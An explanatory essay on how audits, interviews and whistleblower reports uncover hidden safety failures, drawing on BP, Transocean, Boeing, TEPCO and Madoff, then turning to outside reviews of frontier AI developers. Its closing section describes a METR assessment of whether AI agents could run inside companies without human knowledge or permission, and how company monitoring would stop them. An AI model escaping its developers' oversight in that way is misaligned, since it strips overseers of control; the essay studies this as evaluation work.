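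Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon and leased it to BP, commissioned a similar study from Lloyd's Register, a British inspection company. Two inspectors were on the rig from 12 to 16 March 2010 and held focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to Parker Waichman LLP, a law firm that summarised the *New York Times*'s reporting. On the day of the explosion, 79 of the 126 people aboard worked for Transocean. If the number was similar in March, the inspectors spoke to about half of the Transocean workers aboard.

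According to the newspaper extract in SEJ's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety*, the workers said they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig" and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. Some also believed equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) examines the explosion on 20 April, which killed 11 of the crew. Its findings resemble the workers' complaints. According to the news report *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011), poor maintenance, inadequate training, and bypassed alarms and automatic shutdown systems together kept the crew from shutting down the well after it blew.

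Confidentiality probably helped employees speak up in these studies, and so did the subject. A worker can say that management cares most about money without confessing to anything or informing on a colleague. He also doesn't need secret information, because anyone who has waited months for a repair has some evidence of the company's priorities.

In the earlier model of silent interviewees, if everyone on a rig knows about neglected maintenance and each person has a 10% chance of mentioning it, an auditor who interviews forty people has a 98.5% chance of hearing about it. If only one worker in twenty knows, the chance falls to 18%.

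### Why the warnings did not prevent the explosions

Parus received the facts he had asked for two months before the explosion. But the CSB traced many of the refinery's deficiencies to decisions by BP executives in London. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, the CSB found that BP's top management had cut budgets despite serious safety deficiencies at Texas City, and that neither the chief executive nor the board had exercised effective oversight of safety. On that account, Parus could not fix his plant's most important problems, even though he had commissioned the study.

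Two months is also a short time to change what a workforce believes about its managers. And nobody could work out from a ranking of management's values which unit to shut down. To turn the finding into a repair list, BP would have had to send engineers round the refinery. After the explosion it did send an audit team, which reported in June. Ten of the team's 17 members were senior managers from other BP refineries or from headquarters, yet the team identified about 50 issues for the refinery to address. People from inside the company could see the problems once they were sent to look, though by then they knew that a unit had exploded.

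The last interviews on the Deepwater Horizon took place only 35 days before the explosion. The survey was confidential. Lloyd's Register said in a statement to Energy Voice that Transocean had commissioned it to understand its own safety culture, and the *New York Times* revealed its contents only in July. Confidentiality probably made the crew more candid, but it also meant that Transocean alone could decide how urgent their answers were. Acting on them would have been expensive, because a rig can't drill while it is stopped for maintenance.

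Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also criticised Transocean after inspecting four of its North Sea rigs in 2009. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* describes the leaked report, in which inspectors praised the company's training and its communication about incidents but warned that a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" could compromise safety. The inspectors reached much the same view as the Lloyd's Register interviewers had on other rigs with other crews, which is good evidence that the fear did not come from one bad supervisor in the Gulf of Mexico.

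### The expert panel on Boeing

After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered an outside review of how Boeing managed safety. The panel, which included safety culture specialists from NASA, reported its findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Under an ODA, some Boeing employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on behalf of the FAA.

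Boeing's written procedures for managing safety matched the international and American frameworks, and the FAA had accepted the system in 2020. An auditor who read only the documents would probably have passed it. The panel also interviewed people at all levels, from line workers to a member of the board, for at least an hour each. Many employees couldn't show that they knew what the safety management system was for or what they were supposed to do in it. The company could report how many people had completed the training, but it hadn't measured whether they had learned anything. Interviews are good evidence of what staff know, so the finding about employees' poor grasp of the system is among the panel's strongest.

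Employees also distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, Boeing's online channel for reporting concerns, and preferred to tell their managers. But the panel learned that a manager who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate a report from his own chain of command. This weakness would exist even if no manager had ever punished anyone for reporting a concern. The panel could establish it from how the company assigned duties, without deciding whether a particular employee's account of retaliation was true.

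Every request the panel made went through two contacts at Boeing, the company arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees mentioned that its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The interviewees' criticism is more credible because they voiced it under these conditions, but it is impossible to tell how much more they would have said without the briefing.

The panel also decided that Boeing had to prove its commitment to safety. When the panel asked for measurements of how well certain reforms were working and Boeing provided none, it concluded that the company wasn't actively monitoring them. At Whorlton Hall, by contrast, the regulator would take urgent action only if it firmly concluded that staff were abusing patients. Otherwise, the hospital could keep operating with a good rating. Who had to prove what probably affected both outcomes as much as the quality of the interviews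 did.

Boeing is less clearly a successful prediction. The door plug blew out in January 2024, a month before the panel finished, and the panel wrote that serious quality problems made public during its work had "amplified" its concerns. None of its 27 findings mentions workers removing parts without a record, the practice that left investigators with no paperwork for the door plug. Congress had not asked the panel to investigate particular accidents, but the panel spent a year on Boeing's safety culture, and its findings would not have led an inspector to the four missing bolts. The panel also acknowledged that its assessment was mostly qualitative, so its report doesn't show how large the gap between managers and staff was, or whether other manufacturers have a similar one.

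### How accident investigators explain failed audits

Investigators often criticise earlier audits when they write up a disaster. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed such criticism in 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which investigators describe what an audit could have done but didn't. They found nine kinds of failure, which they sorted into four groups:

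- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- Audits did not lead to timely action on known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered.
- Auditors concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards, or missed a threat altogether while praising the organisation's performance, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "failing silently".

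Ali Enterprises is a clear example of silent failure. But when auditors misjudge a threat, or nobody acts on a known problem, somebody has already found at least part of the danger. The CQC had the 2015 allegations in a draft report and BP had the Telos study, so better interviewing alone would not have been enough in either case.

Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give unwarranted assurance. They see it in everyday safety work as well as in accidents. An audit can therefore be uninformative before any accident reveals the problem. The Karachi certificate, for example, was already poor evidence of safe exits before the fire.

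The investigators' explanations call for caution because the investigators knew how each case ended. In *How audits fail*, the evidence for what an audit "could have" achieved is an investigator's opinion, and nobody can rerun the audit to check it. Two decades earlier, *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* (Dekker, 2002), by one of the same authors, warned against faulting people for not doing what "we now know they should have done" and proposed that investigators reconstruct why those people's actions made sense at the time.

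Trenholm defended the CQC with a similar argument, telling the committee that nobody had found evidence of abuse in 2015 and that the only certainty was what *Panorama* had filmed in 2019. He was right that footage from 2019 can't prove allegations from 2015. But the inspectors didn't need proof to look further, because they had patients' accusations, a note about ignoring such accusations and a summary that suggested otherwise. Auditing standards in accountancy require extra work when sources conflict like this, whatever is discovered later.

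Safety professionals disagree about whether to judge an audit by a later accident. In a survey reported in Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety*, about 30% of respondents agreed that an audit followed by a major accident was an audit failure. But an accident doesn't prove that the audit was poor, because the organisation may have ignored an auditor's good work, or the sample the auditor examined may not have contained the fault.

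### Why famous disasters can't give a failure rate

Most of these cases are known only because a disaster happened, and disasters are more likely to follow some audits than others. The failure rate in these cases, two in five, is therefore not a reliable estimate for such audits in general.

Suppose auditors visit 200 plants that have a serious problem and find it at half of them. Managers usually fix a problem once they know about it, so disasters later occur at only one of the 100 plants where auditors found the problem, compared with five of the 100 where they missed it. Someone who studied only those six disasters would think that auditors miss five problems out of six, when they miss half.

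If the auditors instead found 80% of the problems, there would be an average of two disasters at the 40 plants where they missed the problem and 1.6 at the other 160. More than half of all disasters would still follow an audit that missed the problem. But judging audits by disasters can also make them look better than they are, because most missed problems never come to light. In the original example, 95 of the 100 plants with an undetected problem have no disaster, so their clean reports still look correct.

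The successful audits we know about are an unrepresentative sample. The Telos and Lloyd's Register studies are famous because people died soon afterwards. If a survey at another refinery led managers to repair a faulty unit and prevented an explosion, journalists had no reason to ask for it. The famous cases therefore don't show that warnings are usually ignored.

False alarms are missing from the record too. Workers at many refineries may think management cares most about money. Suppose workers would say so at every dangerous refinery and at half of the safe ones. The complaint would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a 20% chance of serious danger to 33%. That is enough to justify an inspection but not to predict an explosion. Inspectors also found a blame culture on the four North Sea rigs, for example, but none of them had a disaster on the scale of the Deepwater Horizon's.

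Whorlton Hall is enough to show that a long series of clean visits doesn't rule out serious harm, whatever the overall failure rate of audits. How cases were chosen also matters little for comparisons within one organisation. At Boeing, the same panel in the same year found that procedures met the standard but employees couldn't explain them. Reading the procedures could not have revealed what the employees didn't know.

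Workers told interviewers about conditions that most of them lived with, such as fear of reprisals, late maintenance and confusing procedures. Interviews seem to have been much worse at exposing what a small group did in private and had reason to hide. This fits the model of silent interviewees. The locked exits in Karachi fit it less well, since everyone there could have known about them. The auditors missed them even though they could have checked the exits themselves.

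Five cases can't firmly establish such a pattern, partly because the clients in the successful audits also had different aims from those in the failures. Parus wanted the brutal facts, Transocean wanted to understand its own culture, and Congress wanted an outside opinion on Boeing, whereas factory owners who need a certificate to win orders want the certificate. The surveys may have worked because the auditors asked ordinary workers in confidence, or because the client was prepared to hear the answer. Comparing famous cases can't separate these explanations, but experiments that change how auditors are chosen and paid can at least test the effect of the client's interests.

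## How much weight should a whistleblower's claim carry when other staff deny it?

Suppose an employee of the plant with 400 staff tells an auditor that the night crew switches off the pressure alarm, and everyone else the auditor asks denies it. The auditor can't settle the matter by counting how many people are on each side, because one person who has seen the alarm switched off knows more about it than thirty people who work elsewhere. Knowing how often such claims are true would help, but most published statistics don't measure this.

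### What the statistics count

Employees expose a large share of the corporate fraud that comes to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection did not rely on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Employees, journalists and industry regulators also played important parts. An earlier version of the paper credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%.

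ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an international association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 more recent cases in 143 countries and territories. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), 43% of the frauds came to light after a tip, so employees' tips exposed about 24% of them.

These percentages show who revealed known frauds. An auditor needs to know how likely a claim is to be true, which also depends on how many false claims employees make. If employees' tips exposed 240 frauds out of 1,000 and employees also made 60 false accusations, 80% of their accusations would be true. If they made 2,160 false accusations, only 10% would be true.

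The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, publishes more relevant figures because it counts claims. According to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, it substantiated an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors over five years, and 47% of concerns about other users of nuclear materials, such as fuel factories and hospitals. A concern is substantiated if the NRC finds that the evidence supports it.

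But the other 78% of reactor concerns were not all false. If the NRC can confirm every true concern, 22% of the concerns are true, but if it can confirm only half of the true ones, 44% are. The NRC cannot properly test every concern. In 2024, an anonymous informant claimed that staff at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois felt unable to raise safety problems, but gave too little detail for the NRC to evaluate the claim. By April 2025, the NRC had closed about a quarter of the previous year's discrimination complaints that met its initial test. In 83% of those closed cases, the person had dropped the complaint before the NRC reached a conclusion.

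The NRC's figures also include many claims that don't come from whistleblowers. Companies reported 48% of the concerns about deliberate or reckless violations in 2024, often after an internal investigation. The substantiation rate also depends on whether allegations or individual concerns are counted. One allegation typically contains one to three concerns, and NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (2026) counts an allegation as substantiated if the agency has substantiated at least one of them. If a worker raised three concerns and the agency substantiated one, that table would count the whole allegation as substantiated, while a count of concerns would show one in three.

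The auditor at the plant therefore can't use 22% or 47% as the probability that her informant is right. But it would be unreasonable to dismiss such a claim without examining it, because a regulator that investigates thousands of details, and can't always confirm them, still finds support for a substantial minority.

### One claim and thirty denials

The effect of denials depends on who makes them. Imagine 10,000 plants, of which 10% have a disabled alarm. Suppose an employee reports a disabled alarm at 5% of the plants that have one and, through error or malice, at 0.5% of those that don't. A report is then ten times as likely if the alarm is disabled, so its likelihood ratio is 10. The auditor then interviews thirty other people, and none of them reports the problem. The table uses the earlier formula for interviews that produce no reports, and assumes that each person who knows about the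 alarm has a 20% chance of admitting it.

| What the auditor has learned | Plants with the problem | Plants without it | Probability of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| An employee makes the claim | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| The claim, then silence from 30 people across the plant | 37 | 45 | 45% |
| The claim, then silence from 30 people in maintenance | 2.1 | 45 | 4.5% |
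| The same, with a 50% chance that maintenance has been silenced together | 26 | 45 | 37% |

Thirty independent denials from maintenance staff nearly refute the claim, although thirty denials from across the plant would hardly weaken it. But if managers may have told the maintenance department what to say, the probability that the claim is true stays at 37%. Managers are more likely to coach staff once they hear about the complaint, so the auditor should interview the department before then if she can.

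The NRC faced a similar situation in 2024 at St. Lucie, a nuclear plant in Florida, where allegations from people on site rose from four to 20 in a year. Many concerned a "chilled" workplace, where people feel discouraged from raising safety problems. One inspection team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that staff felt free to speak. Another team interviewed about 75 people in operations, the department most of the complaints were about. It found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. Both teams may have been right about the people they interviewed, but the first team's interviews provided little evidence about operations.

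Denials deserve more weight when they come from people in a position to know about the alleged problem. At the Quad Cities nuclear plant, allegations rose from three to 11, with security the most common subject. The NRC spoke to 179 people there, including security staff, and judged that they could raise concerns without fear. A jump in complaints is a reason to investigate, but it may overstate the problem.

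The likelihood ratio of 10 is the least certain number in the example. A vague rumour about alarms might have a ratio of 2, which would raise a prior of 10% only to 18%. A dated photograph of the alarm switched off might have a ratio of 100, which would raise it to 92%.

The auditor can also look for evidence beyond what staff say. Suppose the plant's control computer records when the alarm is off, nobody in maintenance can alter the record, and checking it would reveal a real problem 95% of the time. A clean record would lower the probability that the whistleblower is right from 53% to about 5%, nearly as much as thirty independent interviews in maintenance. Even at 5%, the auditor should probably test the alarm, since that takes a few minutes and an undetected rise in pressure could kill people.

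### Tokyo Electric

In July 2000, a man who had worked on inspections for General Electric (GE) wrote to the Japanese government about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's official chronology, *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), summarises his letter. He said he had been made to sign a report on a 1989 inspection that left out cracks in six places in a steam dryer, which removes water droplets from a reactor's steam. He claimed the cracks were bad enough that the dryer needed replacing.

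The next day, the ministry asked the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, to look into it. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company said within hours that it couldn't confirm the problem, and that an official inspection in September found nothing.

Neither result was strong evidence against the informant. An afternoon was too short to investigate an eleven-year-old report properly. The September inspectors were looking for old damage, but the company had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment, according to sources cited in Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*. If so, the inspectors would have found nothing whether or not the claim was true.

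The officials spent more than a year in exchanges with Tokyo Electric, the company the informant had accused. They did not decide to ask GE, whose staff had done the inspections, until October 2001. GE was not fully independent, since Tokyo Electric was its client and some of its own employees were implicated, but it had its own knowledge of the work. In March 2002 it told the regulator that it suspected falsification in other reports too. By August the regulator and Tokyo Electric were announcing 29 suspected cases from the late 1980s and the 1990s.

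Tokyo Electric found improper conduct, such as hiding facts or altering records, in 16 of the 29 cases. Both the company and the regulator found nothing wrong in the other 13, so even a well-founded accusation led to many suspicions that didn't hold up. In its report, *当社原子力発電所の点検・補修作業に係るGE社指摘事項に関する調査報告書* (2002), the company apologised for the concealment but maintained that staff had judged the equipment safe each time. Employees who thought the equipment was safe may have honestly denied that there was a safety problem, even though the records were false.

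In October 2002, the company disclosed that staff had pumped compressed air into a reactor's containment vessel during leak tests in 1991 and 1992 to make the leak rate look lower. The government classed this as obstruction of its inspections and planned to shut the reactor for a year. An investigator who had investigated only the informant's original claim about the steam dryer would have missed this more serious misconduct.

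The officials also treated the informant badly. On 25 December 2000, according to The Japan Times, they sent Tokyo Electric documents that included his name and signature. He had asked in August to remain anonymous, but in November he agreed that the people concerned could know his identity, so the officials may have thought they had permission. A review committee nevertheless called it extremely inappropriate to give the company personal information that the investigation might not need. The company could have looked up a report on a steam dryer without knowing who had complained about it. The committee also criticised the officials for not contacting the informant directly at an early stage, even though he was the only person they knew of who wanted to tell them more.

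### Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, confessed in December 2008 to running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general, reports that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations.

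Most of the complaints about Madoff came from outsiders, such as investors and a hedge fund manager, so the SEC didn't have to decide whether to believe an insider's account. The complaints mainly gave arguments that the SEC could check. One listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Internal emails from another firm explained that Madoff couldn't be trading as many options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) as he claimed. The exchanges handled too few options, and nobody would plausibly have taken the other side of so many private trades.

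Madoff told SEC examiners that he no longer used options, which contradicted the strategy he claimed to follow, but they dropped the subject, according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. A fraudster and an honest broker would both have denied fraud, so his denial was almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). His answer about options was more useful because it was specific enough to be proved false.

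The SEC had several chances to check his trades with somebody else:

- In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a central institution that holds securities for brokers. They got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for data on his trades. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
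- In a parallel examination, an official asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use how much he had traded. It answered that there had been no activity in his account during the period. The official didn't follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the answer.

When investigators later asked Madoff for his DTC account number, he expected them to call DTC on the Monday and expose him, according to the ABA Journal. They never called. Calling would have been the same kind of check as asking the gas supplier how many cylinders the chemical plant had bought, and would have taken about as much effort.

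The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff influenced staff's work. It describes inexperienced teams who looked for a different offence and accepted implausible answers.

Kotz wrote after Madoff had confessed, with about 3.7 million emails to search, and his testimony doesn't show how many equally detailed complaints about other brokers were wrong. These limits matter less than usual here because a call to the Depository Trust Company would have cleared an honest broker as easily as it would have exposed Madoff. The SEC could have made that call without first deciding whom to believe.

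### When the accuser is wrong

Renault gave too much weight to accusations that the accused executives denied. In August 2010, the French carmaker received an anonymous letter accusing a senior executive of corruption. Its security staff then reported that three executives had foreign bank accounts containing payments for company secrets. All three denied it. Renault dismissed them in January 2011, and its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, said on television that the company was certain of its case. In March, the Paris prosecutor announced that investigators had found no such accounts. Ghosn apologised, and a member of Renault's security staff came under investigation for fraud.

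The bank details seemed to support the letter, but they came from a paid source the security man refused to name. Nobody else at Renault could tell whether the source had seen the accounts, or even existed. The executives' denials could not have cleared them, since guilty men would have denied the allegations too. Renault suspended the three executives before it brought in prosecutors, who could check the accounts.

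An Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball" made a false claim that had grave consequences. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Searchers found no such laboratories afterwards, and in 2011 the engineer admitted that he had made the story up.

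German intelligence had largely kept American officials from questioning him, so they had to judge his claims while knowing little about him. Later checks showed that he had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have begun working on the laboratories. Washington received many of his reports, but because they all came from one person, their number didn't make the claim more likely to be true.

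Iraqi scientists had told UN inspectors that the country no longer had such weapons, and this proved largely true. Outsiders still had good reasons not to rely on their denials. Iraq had hidden an earlier biological weapons programme until 1995, and a scientist who contradicted the government risked his life. He would have denied having weapons whether or not they existed, so his denial should have barely changed what officials believed, and it gave them no reason to trust Curveball.

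An auditor with only interviews would have found these four cases hard to tell apart, because each had a confident accusation, a firm denial, and people with a strong interest in one answer.

### How to check a claim

The auditor should talk to the informant first, if she can reach him safely, and find out what he saw himself and what he heard from others. If he and a colleague both describe the same incident, but the colleague heard about it from him, she has only one witness. She should also ask when he was there, who else was present, and what record would show that he is wrong. An honest informant can often answer the last question, and his answer may save her days of searching.

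The auditor can then check whether the whistleblower was in a position to see what he describes. A roster might show that he was on leave on the night in question. That would be a serious problem, but people misremember dates, so she should ask him about it before discarding the rest of his account. Curveball's employment history was a more serious problem because it cast doubt on how he could have known anything about the laboratories.

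Most claims contain several parts, and some are easier to check than others:

| Part of the claim | Where to check | What it means if the check doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm can be switched off by hand | The alarm itself | The informant misunderstood the equipment, or is inventing |
| It was off on two nights in March | The control computer's log | Strong evidence against the claim, if the log covers those nights |
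| The night crew switched it off | Rosters and badge records | Perhaps somebody else did it |
| The head of maintenance knew | Messages and meeting notes | Very little, since someone may have told him in person |

If the first part of the claim is true, it adds little to the informant's credibility, because a liar who works at the plant would also know how the alarm works. Log entries showing that the alarm was off are much stronger evidence, because they would be unlikely if it had never been off. Some parts of the claim may also be true and others false. The alarm may have been off for authorised repairs, in which case the informant honestly and accurately reported that it was off but misunderstood what he saw. Or he may be right about the alarm and wrong about the boss, and then the auditor should get the alarm fixed before settling who is to blame.

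The records should come from outside the group under suspicion, as with DTC or the gas supplier. Asking the accused organisation for them is still worthwhile, because its answer may be specific enough to test. But the investigator shouldn't treat "we could not confirm this" as a finding until she knows what the organisation looked at and whether the evidence would have survived.

Managers often respond to an accusation by pointing out that the informant has a grudge or wants money. This is a reason to check more carefully, but it doesn't refute the claim. Someone the company has just dismissed is more likely to make a false accusation, but also has less to lose by making a true one. Suppose dismissal raises the chance that someone makes a claim from 5% to 7% where the problem exists, and from 0.5% to 1% where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio then falls from 10 to 7. If the problem had a 10%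 probability before the claim, its probability afterwards falls from 53% to 44%, and the auditor would investigate in either case.

A financial reward may weaken a whistleblower's claim less than one would expect. In some cases, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive part of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards influenced whether fraud was detected without increasing the number of frivolous lawsuits. However, the law requires the government to investigate those claims, whereas Renault paid for information that nobody had tested.

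The auditor's findings should distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims she couldn't test. If the control computer keeps its log for only a month and the claim concerns last winter, "unsubstantiated" would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean "false", so it would be clearer to write that the relevant log no longer exists.

### Why acting only on reports can silence informants

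An investigator can reveal who an informant is without naming him. Few people could have known what a particular inspection of a steam dryer left out, so Tokyo Electric might have guessed who had complained from an investigator's question alone. Similarly, the NRC doesn't publish allegation counts for most small sites, because employers there would have a better chance of identifying the person who complained.

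In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse this problem as a game between an investigator, a manager who may be misbehaving, and an employee who may report him. The investigator can't verify the employee's report before deciding whether to step in, and the manager can threaten to punish the employee for reporting him.

Suppose the investigator visits only when she gets a report. The manager can then infer from a visit that somebody has talked, and if only one technician knows about the alarm, he knows who it was. He can threaten in advance to punish the technician if the investigator ever comes. If the threat works, he never has to carry it out. The investigator then receives no reports, makes no visits, and may conclude that the plant is safe.

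The investigator can weaken the manager's threat to punish the technician for reporting by also visiting plants at random, so that a visit is weaker evidence of a report. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the technician will report him this year, and the investigator visits every plant with a report and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such plants, she visits 50 because of reports and 190 at random. A manager who sees her arrive can then be only about 21% sure that his technician reported him. If he punishes the technician anyway, he will usually be punishing someone who kept quiet, so the technician gains less by staying silent.

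Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that investigators who respond too readily to reports will stop receiving them. A good policy has to make the link between reports and interventions less predictable, which can mean sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not intervening after one. The survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, which Chassang helped design, applied the same idea by adding false "yes" answers to hide the real ones.

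Blurring takes up inspectors' time with random visits, and it can leave people in danger when a true report is ignored. A method with fewer drawbacks is to hide the real check among others. The auditor at the plant could ask for the whole year's logs for all twenty safety alarms, even though she only wants those for one alarm on two nights in March.

Requiring several accusers before acting can discourage witnesses from reporting, even though it seems to protect both informants and the people they accuse. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in the preliminary paper *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model a court that pools accusations to judge whether someone has committed at least one offence, without deciding which. When the punishment is severe, witness reports in their model can become almost worthless as evidence and offences frequent. An offender can act so that when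 one witness has something to report, the others probably don't. A witness who expects to be the only accuser then has little reason to risk retaliation. The model is about courts, and an auditor who only wants to investigate a claim doesn't need enough evidence to convict anyone. She can act on a single report if it leads to something she can check.

Some reports can't wait for a routine visit. If the informant says the alarm is off tonight and the pressure is rising, the auditor has to act at once, even though the crew may work out who told her. She should warn him first if there is time, and record his job and pay before anyone can retaliate.

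## What have outside reviews of AI developers been able to establish?

Frontier AI developers build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some outside reviewers only read what these companies publish, while others have been allowed to test unreleased models or work in company offices. Reviewers have established a good deal about what the companies promise and what their models can do, but much less about how people there behave when safety conflicts with other aims.

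### Published policies and questionnaires

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as how they test their models and whether they protect whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected research papers, test results and other public material up to 3 June 2026. It also surveyed the companies, asking 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Seven experts used this evidence to grade the companies, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

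Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI did not, and the index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a company without a safety team from one that doesn't talk about its team. xAI's silence is still some evidence, since a company with a strong team would normally want customers and recruits to know about it. But the index also counts answering the survey as an indicator, so a low grade partly measures secrecy.

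Written policies can also look better than a company's practice. The experts thought that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonably good, but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Most leading developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company plans to identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with a quotation and their reasoning, so readers can check their judgement. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks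 would score 54%.

These scores apply only to the text of each framework. Anthropic's framework, for example, scored 75% on whether the company has an executive in charge of risk, while the median framework scored zero. A company could employ such an executive without mentioning her in its framework, or mention her and ignore her advice. The criteria also cover risk culture, but a framework can't show whether managers listen to an engineer who objects just before a launch. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their documents promise, and that the scores reflect whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

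Their findings on wording matter more to an auditor, who needs definite criteria for judging a company's conduct. For important actions such as pausing development, most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". If a company has promised only to consider a pause, the minutes of one meeting could prove that it kept its promise, whatever it decided. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could therefore make vague promises safer for a company than precise ones.

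Documents give firm evidence of whether a promise has changed, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach certain danger levels. The documents can't show whether a company would have kept its original pledge. The institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

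### Company answers combined with tests

Reviewers can rely less on a company's word if the company lets them test its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could start running inside a company without human knowledge or permission.

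Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works towards an answer. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored these models. METR sorted the facts under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation: whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would leave them an opportunity.

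The evidence was stronger for some headings than for others. METR could test the agents' abilities by giving them tasks, so its conclusions about means rested partly on direct evidence. Its conclusions about opportunity depended more on what the companies told it about their safeguards, though less so at Anthropic, where a separate exercise had let an outsider play the attacker. Even for the tests, METR presumably had to take each company's word that it had provided its most capable model.

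The terms of publication also affect what readers can conclude. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could withhold non-public information about themselves. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. A company could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, provided it left before approving any information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

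METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some supporting details were removed without a note. It also acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A criticism in the report is therefore fairly strong evidence, because METR kept it despite these pressures, while the absence of criticism is weaker evidence about a company.

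These terms did not become standard. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. A reader who missed that note might have assumed the June evaluation was as independent as the earlier report.

### Staff estimates compared with internal data

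Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing. It also read employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR could therefore compare what staff believed with what the company had measured, just as the auditor at the chemical plant compared the technicians' answers with the supplier's records.

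In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, by contrast, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because how fast one person works is not the same as how fast the company progresses.

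Both figures could be right. Suppose half the time it takes to improve a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The company would then improve models only about 1.8 times as fast. Each employee may have judged their own work correctly without being able to see the pace of the whole company, much as the purchasing clerk knew about the cylinders but not the tests.

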